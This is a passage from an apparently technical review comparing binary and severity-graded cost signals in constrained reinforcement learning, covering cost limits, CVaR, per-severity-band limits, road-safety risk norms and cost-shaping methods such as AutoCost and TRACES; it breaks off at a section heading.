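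Safety Gym's robots do have that kind of control, because they choose their speed. The combined cost also adds together different kinds of events, such as entering a painted circle and hitting a moving gremlin. If a robot hits a pillar and then leans on it, the first step probably does most of the harm, but every later step adds the same cost.

How unsafe steps are spread across episodes can also matter. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines the worst tenth of episodes in navigation tasks crowded with hazards. It tests four families of methods with stronger constraints than the usual limit on average cost. As each method penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero, but the average total cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose, possibly because the hazards lie where the robot has to go to do its job. If doubling the time in contact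 more than doubles the harm, one of two policies with the same average total cost may be riskier because its bad episodes are much worse.

Some of the methods in those experiments drew a quarter of their training examples from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. This would concentrate training on the worst contacts if the cost were graded, but with a binary cost all unsafe steps tie for the highest value, so the sampling can only favour unsafe steps over safe ones.

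Ray and colleagues did not measure harm per unsafe step, so their experiments do not test the claim for their own tasks. They used the claim only to defend cost rate as a measure of training. That defense holds if an unsafe step below the limit is about as risky as one above it. The claim is much weaker as a basis for choosing between policies, because training can change h(π). When going faster brings more reward, a binary limit leaves the agent an incentive to make faster, more harmful contacts, as on route B.

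### If no contact is allowed

One reply is that severity doesn't matter because a safe robot should never touch a hazard. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) takes this position in its comparison of algorithms, using a binary cost for every task and looking for policies that incur no cost. It leaves out graded costs, such as a car's distance from the edge of the road, on the grounds that they rely too heavily on specialist knowledge and are sometimes impractical for complex tasks.

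The reply is mathematically right for a limit of exactly zero. If a graded cost is positive for every contact and zero otherwise, its average total is zero only when the probability of contact is zero. The same is true of a binary cost, so exactly the same policies meet the limit under either cost. In the route example, A, B and C would all fail a limit of zero, whatever their speeds.

But trained agents often don't reach zero cost. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) replaced the usual Safety Gym limit of 25 with zero, and the Lagrangian methods it tested became unstable in training and could not earn a reasonable reward. Setting the limit to zero also does not guarantee zero violations. When every available policy makes some contact, someone has to decide which is least bad, and comparing counts of unsafe steps can lead to the wrong choice.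 *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* measures the percentage of steps that incur a cost and describes this as an indication of how safe the agent is. For any agent above zero, that percentage, like the total, does not show how severe the violations are.

Sometimes no policy can avoid contact. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) studies cars that are about to hit something, when steering and braking can still make the collision less severe. A binary cost gives no incentive to brake if the collision will happen anyway.

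The same problem arises during training. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that learn by trial and error, without a model of the world or a store of past experience, must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A robot that learns this way in the real world will hit things, even if its final policy never does. How hard it hits them matters, but a binary cost does not record it.

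## What a cost limit means for binary and for graded costs

A binary cost leaves out severity, but it gives the cost limit a clear meaning. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25, for example, allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps. A limit of 25 on a sum of depths, speeds and contact penalties is much harder to interpret, because the designer first has to find out the typical total.

### Setting the limit as a rate

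Roy, Girgis and colleagues derived this advantage mathematically in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They were training video game characters and wanted to let designers state directly how often a character may do something.

Let cₜ be one if the character shows some behaviour at step t and zero otherwise. The quantity under the limit is the expected discounted sum

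C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ].

The expected value of an indicator is the probability of the event it indicates. If pₜ is the probability of the behaviour at step t, then C(π) = Σₜ γᵗ pₜ. Now let Z = Σₜ γᵗ, which depends only on the discount factor and the episode length. Multiplying and dividing by Z gives

C(π) = Z × Σₜ (γᵗ/Z) pₜ = Z × P(behaviour).

The weights γᵗ/Z add up to one, so P(behaviour) is the probability of seeing the behaviour at a step drawn at random with those weights. The limit C(π) ≤ d is therefore equivalent to P(behaviour) ≤ d/Z. A designer who will accept the behaviour in 1% of steps can set d to 0.01 × Z without any trial runs.

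In an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, Z is 1,000 and the limit is 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, Z is about 100 and the limit is 1, but the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. Roy and colleagues avoided this distortion by comparing the desired rate with the unweighted average of the indicator over all steps in a training batch.

They contrasted this with earlier experiments on simulated robots, in which researchers chose their limits only after training an agent without constraints to see what cost totals it produced. A binary cost can still depend on trial runs if researchers use them to set the threshold that determines when the cost applies, as they did for Safety-Gymnasium's speed thresholds.

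A designer can also easily change an indicator cost from forbidding a behaviour to requiring it, by replacing cₜ with 1 − cₜ. Changing the sign of an arbitrary cost is riskier, because a bonus at each step can teach an agent to prolong the episode and a penalty can teach it to end the episode early.

The same algebra works for a graded cost, except that the last line becomes Z times the average cost per step. The unit determines whether a limit on that average is meaningful. An average depth of 0.003 metres is hard to judge. If the cost were the probability of injuring someone in that step, the limit would be a rate of injuries, which is at least as meaningful as a rate of contacts. The indicator's advantage is that it gives an interpretable limit without the need to construct such a unit.

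### Why fixed penalties were hard to tune

Roy and colleagues also measured how hard it is to get the desired behaviour by subtracting penalties from the reward. In their test task, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent for each combination of weights for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

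| Requirements | Combinations of weights | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the main task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the main task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all the requirements and did the main task well |

These searches are strong evidence for using limits instead of fixed penalties, but they don't show whether binary or graded costs work better, because every penalty in them was binary. Limits did not remove every difficulty. With five limits at once, the agent stayed within them but failed at its main task until the researchers added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

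### Labels from people

When nobody can write a formula for what is unsafe, a person has to judge it. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prefer binary labels for these judgments, arguing that people find them more intuitive than numbers and give them more consistently.

For consistency they cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), but that study did not ask anyone to label a clip safe or unsafe. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal or said they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. A safe-or-unsafe label is an absolute judgement, like a score, and two raters can draw the line in different places.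 The researchers also measured how well agents learned from comparisons and from scores, using a program to supply both. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on Atari games.

Chirra and colleagues cite *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) for the claim that binary labels are simpler. Wachi and colleagues state as a premise, without citing evidence, that safety feedback is often only binary, particularly when it comes from people. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) starts from the same premise.

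Chirra and colleagues generated their labels with a script that read the simulator's true cost, and they recommend a trial with real people. On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, their agent came within about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained on the true cost. An algorithm can evidently learn well from accurate binary labels, but it is not yet known whether people give them more consistently than grades. That seems likely for a question like "did the robot touch the vase?" and much less likely for one like "was that overtaking manoeuvre unsafe?"

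The finding by Christiano and colleagues actually points to a way of grading severity: show people two contacts and ask which is worse. Their method turns choices into numbers by assuming that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' total scores. A difference of one point means that raters choose the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time. Ray and colleagues noted that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. The resulting scale would order contacts by how bad they look, although a contact with twice the score would not necessarily do twice the harm.

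### Weights, simulated forces and saturation

Anyone who proposes a graded cost has to defend its weights, including how many seconds in a hazard count as much as knocking over a vase. Adding up binary costs gives every unsafe step the same weight, and that choice needs a defence too. The equal weighting is at least obvious to readers, whereas a weight of 0.37 can look like a measurement even if someone chose it arbitrarily.

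Another reason for caution is that the peak force in a simulated collision depends partly on how soft the designer makes MuJoCo's contacts. Detecting whether two objects touched is usually more reliable. A designer can also base severity on the robot's speed just before impact, which depends far less on the contact model. Sorting speeds into a few wide bands requires only moderate accuracy.

Ray and colleagues also argued that safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes a system "meaningfully or usefully safer". They therefore preferred a cost limit to methods that trade off several objectives without a cut-off. This is a reasonable argument for a limit, but a limit can apply to a total of graded costs as easily as to a count of binary ones.

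It also isn't clear that reducing risk stops mattering below the chosen limit, and Ray and colleagues' own cost rate counts unsafe steps below that limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the ways ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, gives for deciding how much risk to accept. One is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which engineers consider whether they can feasibly reduce the risk further. Under that principle, a robot that averages 24 unsafe steps is not safe enough if an easy change would bring the average down to 5.

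### When light contacts pay for a grave one

Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 0.01 to a light contact and 1 to a grave one, and limits the average total cost to 1 per episode. A robot that makes light contact 100 times in every episode meets the limit exactly, and so does a robot that has one grave collision in every episode.

With graded costs, the agent can trade light contacts against grave ones during training. A Lagrangian method multiplies all costs by the same λ, so a grave contact lowers the agent's objective by λ and a light one by 0.01λ. If the agent can avoid 100 light contacts while giving up little reward, it can use the room this leaves under the limit for one violent shortcut.

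A binary cost assigns 1 to both light and grave contacts, so a policy can offset a grave contact by avoiding a single light one. With a graded cost, it must avoid 100 light contacts to offset a grave one, and a designer who thinks 100 is too few can raise the number. If a grave contact has cost w and the limit is d, the policy can average at most d/w grave contacts per episode. When w is 1,000 and d is 1, that is one grave contact per 1,000 episodes.

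If 100 bruises really are as bad as one broken arm, a limit on expected harm should let a robot cause one instead of the other. But some people think that preventing bruises, however many, can never justify a death. They would object to any fixed weights for the two harms, and they need a different kind of limit.

### A limit for each severity band

One solution is to sort contacts into bands by severity and give each band its own indicator and limit. The bands might be based on levels of human injury, but impact speed is enough to show how they work.

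1. The designer chooses a boundary, here 0.5 metres per second.
2. In the first step of each contact, the simulator reads the speed. It sets the slow cost to one if the speed is below the boundary, and the fast cost to one otherwise.
3. The designer sets a limit for each cost: 0.2 slow contacts per episode, or one in five episodes, and 0.002 fast contacts, or one in 500.
4. During training, each cost has its own Lagrange multiplier.

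The table compares three policies over 1,000 episodes. The single binary total is capped at 0.202, the sum of the two limits. The graded total adds 0.01 for each slow contact and 1 for each fast one, and is capped at 0.004, the total for a policy exactly at both limits.

| Policy | Slow contacts | Fast contacts | Binary total per episode | Graded total per episode | Within both band limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
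| Careful | 150 | 1 | 0.151 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Hasty | 20 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | No |
| Trading | 0 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0030 | No |

All three policies meet the binary limit, and the careful policy looks worst. The graded limit rules out the hasty policy but accepts the trading one, which makes fewer slow contacts than allowed and uses the rest of that allowance for fast ones. Only the band limits rule out both the hasty and trading policies. They would also have ruled out the fast routes B and C in the earlier example. Roy and colleagues' derivation applies to each band, so both band limits still have a clear meaning.

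As described, the bands let a robot that has reached its limit for slow contacts, but not for fast ones, stay within the slow limit by hitting things harder. The designer can prevent this by applying the first limit to all contacts and the second only to those above the boundary speed. A contact at 5 metres per second still counts the same as one at 0.5, and distinguishing them requires more bands.

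*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an agent can follow separate limits. It trained one policy on a car task, then changed the allowances for hazards, vase contact and vase speed. Relaxing only the hazard allowance raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and relaxing only the vase speed allowance raised the vase speed cost from 1.67 to 5.16. When only the contact allowance was relaxed, the contact cost rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, because the agent rarely touched vases. These allowances divide unsafe events mostly by kind. Limits on severity bands would use the same method, but the experiment doesn't test them.

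A policy with several limits has to satisfy all of them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) expresses this as an intersection, in which an action is safe only if it is safe for every cost, given what remains of each allowance. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes redundant limits, such as those on collisions and high speed, from conflicting ones, such as those on high speed and low speed. Limits on different severity bands will probably overlap a good deal, since driving more slowly reduces fast contacts and often prevents contact altogether.

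A cost limit is harder to enforce when the events it covers are rare. If the limit is one fast contact in 500 episodes, a policy with three in 1,000 is 50% over it, yet a batch of 30 episodes contains no fast contact about 91% of the time. Most updates to the multiplier are therefore based on batches that show no violation. Even for a policy that never makes fast contact, it would take about 1,500 test episodes to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

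### Maximum frequencies in road safety

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same structure for real automated vehicles. It divides consequences into classes and sets a strict maximum frequency for each. Its example has three classes for injuries and three for lesser events, such as damaged bodywork or forcing another driver to brake hard.

A vehicle's designers cannot control consequences directly, so Warg and colleagues also divide incidents into types, chosen so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 kilometres per hour. Each type can lead to several consequences. If f(j,k) is the frequency with which incidents of type k lead to consequences in class j, and F(j) is the maximum for that class, the vehicle must satisfy

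Σₖ f(j,k) < F(j) for every class j.

Suppose slow collisions happen once in 100,000 hours and 1% of them cause severe injury, while fast collisions happen once in 10 million hours and 50% of them do. Slow collisions then cause 0.10 severe injuries per million hours, and fast ones cause 0.05. The total of 0.15 is within a limit of 0.2 per million hours, although most of the severe injuries come from slow collisions. Bands based only on speed would not show this, because they assign a single outcome to each speed range.

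*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for pedestrians that uses speed bands. The example draws on Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven.

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
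| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

Krook and colleagues then assume that a vehicle on urban roads at 50 kilometres per hour encounters a pedestrian in the road once in 1,000 hours. Dividing 1,000 by each figure in the table gives the largest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter, which is 1% for impacts below 10 kilometres per hour and one in a million for those above 40. In related work they describe, engineers use simulated braking to estimate the probability of each impact speed. If a vehicle would exceed the permitted frequency in any band, it has to drive more slowly on that road.

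No training run is long enough to check such limits by counting incidents. At 0.02 seconds a step, ten million steps cover only about 56 hours of simulated time. Breaking the requirement down by encounter helps, because a simulator can produce encounters on demand, but a rate of one in a million is still hard to verify. Someone must also choose the maximum frequencies in these schemes. Warg and colleagues regard what is safe enough as an open and partly political question.

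### Limiting the worst outcomes

A designer can also put the limit on the worst episodes instead of the average one. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a chosen fraction α, it is the average total cost over the worst α of episodes. To estimate it with α at 0.05, a researcher runs 1,000 episodes, sorts them by total cost and averages the 50 highest totals. The general formula is

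CVaR_α(X) = min over q of { q + E[max(X − q, 0)] / α },

where X is the total cost of an episode. The minimum occurs when q is the total that separates the worst α of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it.

One policy might have a total cost of 1 in every episode, while another has a total cost of 20 in one episode out of 20 and zero in the others. Both average 1 per episode. With α at 0.05, the CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 5 excludes only the second.

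But with CVaR, a robot can still trade light contacts for grave ones within an episode. A robot with 100 contacts at 0.01 in every episode has the same total cost per episode, 1, as a robot with one contact at 1, so their CVaR is the same for every α. To separate them, the designer would have to apply CVaR to the cost of the most severe contact in each episode instead of the sum. That cost is 0.01 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

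CVaR also cannot recover severity from a binary cost. With a binary cost, an episode's total is N, the number of unsafe steps, and CVaR is the average of N over the worst fraction α of episodes. If two robots each touch a pillar for one step in 5% of episodes, one at a crawl and the other at full speed, both have a CVaR of 1 when α is 0.05. A robot that leans gently on the pillar for 50 steps in those episodes has a CVaR of 50. If each episode ends at the first contact, N is zero or one and CVaR is p/α, capped at 1, where p is the probability of contact, so CVaR adds no information beyond p.

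Published tests often limit how many steps are unsafe without accounting for how severe each violation is. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithms on two Safety Gym tasks that charge a cost for contact, with the usual limit of 25. One algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), kept violations fairly low, but at a large loss of reward. WCSAC limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. With the standard indicator cost, these are the episodes with the most unsafe steps, and they need not include the hardest collisions.

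Estimating the tail is difficult in itself. As *GIN* (2022) explains, WCSAC treats the cost as normally distributed, so that it can calculate CVaR from the mean μ and standard deviation σ:

CVaR_α = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. For the erratic policy above, μ is 1 and σ is about 4.4. The formula gives about 10, half the true value of 20, because rare grave events do not follow a normal distribution.

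*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* identifies a related weakness. If WCSAC underestimates the tail early in training, its penalty on cost stays too low and the agent breaks the limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that WCSAC can fail to find a policy within its limit in complex tasks. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses an α of 0.9 in a Safety Gym comparison because that value gave WCSAC its best results. With this setting, WCSAC averages over the worst 90% of outcomes, which is close to an ordinary mean.

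### A strict order of priority

A designer who thinks no number of light contacts is as bad as one grave contact would naturally rank harms by severity and compare the gravest first. The designer keeps only the policies with the lowest achievable rate of grave contacts, narrows those to the ones with the fewest light contacts, and uses reward to choose among the rest. The first part of Ray and colleagues' ranking rule works in a similar way, putting the cost limit ahead of return.

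Applied literally, the rule is too strict. A robot that stays still may have the fewest grave contacts, and it would then rank above every robot that does any work. The rule also gives too much weight to small differences. Suppose that in 10,000 episodes one policy has 10 grave contacts and 50,000 light ones, while another has 11 grave and no light ones. The rule ranks the first policy higher, although chance could easily explain the extra grave contact.

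A tolerance solves most of this. If the designer treats any rate of grave contacts below one in 500 episodes as good enough, both policies pass, and the one with fewer light contacts ranks higher. The rule then closely resembles separate limits for each band, and it differs mainly when no policy can meet them all. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* scores a policy by its worst ratio of cost to limit, so a robot with twice the permitted slow contacts gets the same score as one with twice the permitted fast contacts. Under a priority order, the robot that exceeds only the slow limit would rank higher.

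## Cost shaping: graded signals that help an agent learn

Setting a cost limit does not ensure that an agent can learn to stay within it. An indicator cost is zero at every step outside a hazard, whether the robot is three metres away and leaving or one centimetre away and about to enter. The cost is one at every step inside, so it also provides no information about which direction leads out.

Agents still learn from such costs because most training algorithms also train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the total future cost from each state. After enough episodes in which the robot drives into a hazard, the critic predicts a high total cost for states just outside a hazard, and the policy learns to avoid those states. But the critic can learn this only from episodes with violations, which become rarer as the policy improves.

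Cost shaping adds a denser signal to the cost, or replaces the cost with one, to help the agent learn. A shaped cost can be positive 20 centimetres outside a hazard, where the robot has done no harm. This is acceptable if the trained agent then enters fewer hazards, which is the purpose of shaping. A cost meant to measure severity, however, should be higher when the outcome is worse.

### Adding the probability of a violation

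Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used cost shaping to make up for errors in their own algorithm. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) only approximates the effect of each update on the cost total, so an update can push the policy over the limit. To leave a margin, they put the limit on a larger cost,

C⁺(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) + Δ(s, a, s′),

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. C is an indicator cost, and Δ is never negative. They chose Δ to be the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A small neural network estimates this probability, and the algorithm retrains it at every update. T was 5 for a simple point robot and 20 for the legged robots.

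Suppose the network estimates that a running robot has a 5% chance of crossing the boundary within 20 steps, and a moment later a 60% chance. The indicator is zero both times, while the shaped cost rises from 0.05 to 0.60. The estimate, Δ, depends on how the robot moves under the current policy as well as on its distance from the boundary. A robot that runs steadily alongside the boundary should get a lower value than one that wobbles along the same line.

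In one task used by Achiam and colleagues, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. They trained agents with and without the shaping term Δ and compared them on the original cost C. Shaping generally kept the agents closer to the limit and made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error. The gain was modest because CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping.

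They also mention that Δ smooths out a sparse cost, but the comparison can't show how much this helped, because Δ also leaves a margin, as a lower limit on the plain indicator would have. The margin can also rule out behavior that is within the true limit. With a limit of 10, a robot that spends 4 steps in unsafe states and 40 more at a predicted risk of 0.25 has a true total of 4, but its shaped total is at least 14, so the algorithm treats it as over the limit.

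### Costs based on distance

A designer can also write a formula instead of training a predictor. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the cost in a CMDP as either an indicator or a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, used a function of this second kind for Safety Gym's goal task:

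c = sigmoid(10 × (0.2 − x)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the distance in metres to the nearest hazard. Kim and colleagues do not say which point of the hazard they measure to. If they measure to the centre, and the hazard has a radius of 0.2 metres, the cost compares with an indicator as follows.

| Distance from centre | Indicator cost | Sigmoid cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 0.88 |
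| 0.1 m | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 m (the edge) | Changes from 1 to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid is steepest at the edge, where moving two centimetres closer raises the cost by about 0.05. A metre from the centre, the cost is about 0.0003, so for a distant robot the sigmoid is almost as flat as the indicator.

In a second task, the robot must avoid moving obstacles and wrong buttons as well as hazards. Kim and colleagues kept an indicator for this task because contacts give no dense signal. They used both tasks to compare algorithms, so their results don't show whether the sigmoid itself helped.

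Their work also includes a graded cost that has little to do with harm and was used to teach legged robots a gait. This cost, one of three for these robots, was the fraction of feet that were on the ground when a preset rhythm called for them to be in the air, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues say that following this rhythm is not essential to safety, and they set a loose limit on the cost.

The cost can also be based on distance when collisions are too rare to measure well, as they are in short simulations. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) bases the cost in a simulated motorway-merging task on how close the car comes to other vehicles. Near-collisions happen often enough to show whether behaviour has changed.

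Tomashevskiy used this cost to filter the actions of a trained policy, not to train it. At each step, the filter works out how much cost the car can still afford per step:

τ = (B − cost so far) / (steps remaining),

where B is the budget for the episode. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and 60 steps remaining, τ is 0.1. The filter lowers τ further in dense or changing traffic, then replaces any action whose cost would exceed it.

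Across four driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries also fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic conditions. On the highway task with mild changes in traffic, the collision rate fell from 9.3% to 0.1%, while the minimum distance fell from 19.6 to 15.1. Tomashevskiy interprets this as a sign that the filter is selective and doesn't force the car to keep a large gap everywhere.

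That is plausible, because distance is only part of what makes a situation dangerous. A car that follows another closely at a steady speed may be safer than one that cuts across traffic with a larger gap. Anyone who uses closeness to estimate danger therefore needs to count collisions too, as Tomashevskiy did.

### AutoCost

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) wanted to train agents that never violate a constraint, and first examined why existing methods fail to do so. They trained agents in Safety Gym with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimisation. Both methods reduced the average total cost per episode to 0.5 when that was the limit, but with a limit of zero, their agents still violated constraints after training converged.

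He and colleagues first tried limits below zero, reasoning that agents hover around whatever limit they are given. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1, but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit when costs are never negative, so CPO used every update to reduce cost. Negative limits made no real difference for PPO-Lagrangian. The limit is only a constant in its objective, so lowering it makes the penalty λ grow faster but does not change which policy scores best at a given λ.

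They then tried denser costs. In each of the following, "distance" means the distance to the nearest constraint, such as a hazard.

| Cost per step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| The reduction in distance, or zero if the robot moved away | No violations, but poor reward | Almost no violations, with good reward |
| The reduction in distance, negative if the robot moved away | Violations remained | Violations remained |
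| One unless the robot moved away, otherwise zero | No violations, but very poor reward | Almost no violations, but very poor reward |

The first cost worked well with one algorithm and badly with the other. The third is extremely strict, since even a robot standing still gets a cost of one. He and colleagues concluded that such costs are hard to design by hand and decided to automate the search.

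They kept the original cost and added the output of a very small neural network. It takes eight readings from the robot's lidar, a sensor that detects nearby objects, and only from the channel that detects the hazards or pillars. With one hidden layer of four neurons, the network has 41 adjustable numbers. The search for good values works like selective breeding:

1. The program creates 50 networks with random values.
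2. For each network, it trains one agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian. Both agents learn from the original cost plus the network's output.
3. It ranks the networks by the original cost of the trained agents, averaged over the two algorithms, and keeps the best five. If more than five networks led to zero violations, it keeps the five whose agents earned the most reward.
4. It makes the next generation by adding random noise to the values in these five networks or multiplying them by random factors, then returns to step 2.

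No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but a growing number did in later generations. He and colleagues ran the search on a single task, in which the Point robot had to reach goals among hazards. They reported that the search took 54 hours of computing, compared with about 4 for an ordinary training run.

They then tested the best network, unchanged, on other tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five training runs per method. The Point robot had to reach goals or push a box, with either hazards or pillars in the way. In all four combinations, both algorithms reached zero violations only with the added cost. The same was true for the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, because CPO never learned the task, with or without the added cost. Reward was generally lower with the added cost because the agents behaved more cautiously.

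A map of the network's output shows that the search had found a cost that is high just around the hazard, so it works as a safety margin. He and colleagues compared it with margins they had tuned by hand. One of these, labelled three times the margin, also led to zero violations, but its agents earned much less reward. The search therefore seems to have found a better margin rather than a different kind of protection.

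The original cost reached zero, but the agents never brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero. They probably couldn't have, because the network ends in a sigmoid, whose output is always above zero. The limit therefore kept pushing the agents to reduce the combined cost after the real violations had stopped. Anyone looking only at the combined cost would have concluded that the agents were still unsafe.

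He and colleagues blame the original failures on indicator costs, but their appendix gives the hazard cost as the depth of entry, which is graded. Only the pillar cost is binary. If the appendix is right, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed on the hazard tasks even though the cost was graded inside the hazard. Both a depth cost and an indicator are constant outside the hazard, where the robot still has time to turn away, and the added network supplied a signal there.

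When He and colleagues removed the original cost and kept only the added cost from the network, the agents had far fewer violations than with the original cost alone, but still had some. They note that the network depends on Safety Gym's sensors and that the search used only two algorithms, so a designer might have to repeat the search for a different simulator or algorithm.

### Costs inferred from a single label

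The methods described so far need a simulator that reports each unsafe step or at least the distance to a hazard. A person watching a recording may only be able to say whether the whole episode was safe. If it wasn't, someone still has to work out which steps made it unsafe.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a neural network to predict from the recording so far whether the episode is still safe. They split the predicted probability into one factor for each step,

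P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁,

where pₜ is the predicted probability of safety after step t divided by the probability before it. If a step leaves the probability unchanged, pₜ is 1. If it halves the probability from 0.96 to 0.48, pₜ is 0.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −log pₜ can serve as an ordinary cost, equal to zero in the first case and about 0.69 in the second. Low and Kumar assume that the probability can only fall or stay the same, which keeps the cost from being negative.

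They then train the agent with PPO-Lagrangian under the limit

E[Σₜ −log pₜ] ≤ −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets this limit has an average predicted probability of safety of at least 0.9. That guarantee weakens when Low and Kumar discount the sum to keep it finite over long episodes, because a late drop in the probability then has very little effect on the sum.

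In Low and Kumar's experiments, a script labelled an episode unsafe if it had more than 25 unsafe steps. Their agent saw neither this limit nor the cost of each step, but its average total cost stayed below 25 in all 12 tasks and ranged from 11.3 to 24.1 on the eight from Safety-Gymnasium. An agent that knew the true costs and the limit exceeded 25 on three of these eight. Low and Kumar's agent earned more reward than this agent on one of the eight tasks and between 79% and 99% as much on the other seven.

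The inferred cost, however, gave no advance warning of danger. It usually peaked around the point where the running total reached 25, typically in the five steps just after. Low and Kumar expected some delay because the labels are so sparse. The peak occurs there because the 26th unsafe step causes an episode to be labelled unsafe. An earlier unsafe step may get a much lower cost even if it was physically identical. The inferred cost is graded, but its size mostly reflects the position of the limit and does not depend on how hard the robot hit something.

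*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses a different label, a stop signal at the first unsafe step, and tries to move part of the cost to earlier steps. Its network reads each recording from the start and predicts the total cost, which is either zero or one. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction:

c̃ₜ = Ĉₜ − Ĉₜ₋₁,

where Ĉₜ is the prediction after step t and the prediction before the first step is zero. The last step also gets a correction, equal to the true label minus the final prediction. In a five-step recording that ends in a violation, the costs might be as follows.

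| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted total | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Redistributed cost | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The new costs still add up to one, however bad the predictions are, because the correction cancels any error. In a safe recording, the prediction might rise as the car approaches another vehicle and fall as it backs off. The falling prediction gives negative costs, and the total is zero.

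The total cost of every recording is unchanged, so each policy's average total is also unchanged, and exactly the same policies meet the limit. This proof holds only for undiscounted sums, but the training procedure discounts costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37. If half of it moves to step 50, the total counts as 0.49, which makes the limit somewhat stricter.

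In the driving task, a step was unsafe if the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. A critic trained on the original labels predicted almost no cost until the car was that close. With redistributed costs, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached the other vehicle. Agents trained on the redistributed costs violated the constraint less often than agents trained on the original labels or on a classifier's output, and the researchers report a roughly fivefold reduction across the driving and robot-arm tasks. The method was also less sensitive than either alternative to labels that were up to 15 steps early or late.

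On the driving task, its reward did not differ significantly from that of an agent that ignored safety. With only a few training runs per method, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in reward. The researchers add that the network learns which situations tend to precede violations, which may not be the situations that cause them. They leave severity-graded labels to future work.

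### When shaping leaves the safe policies unchanged

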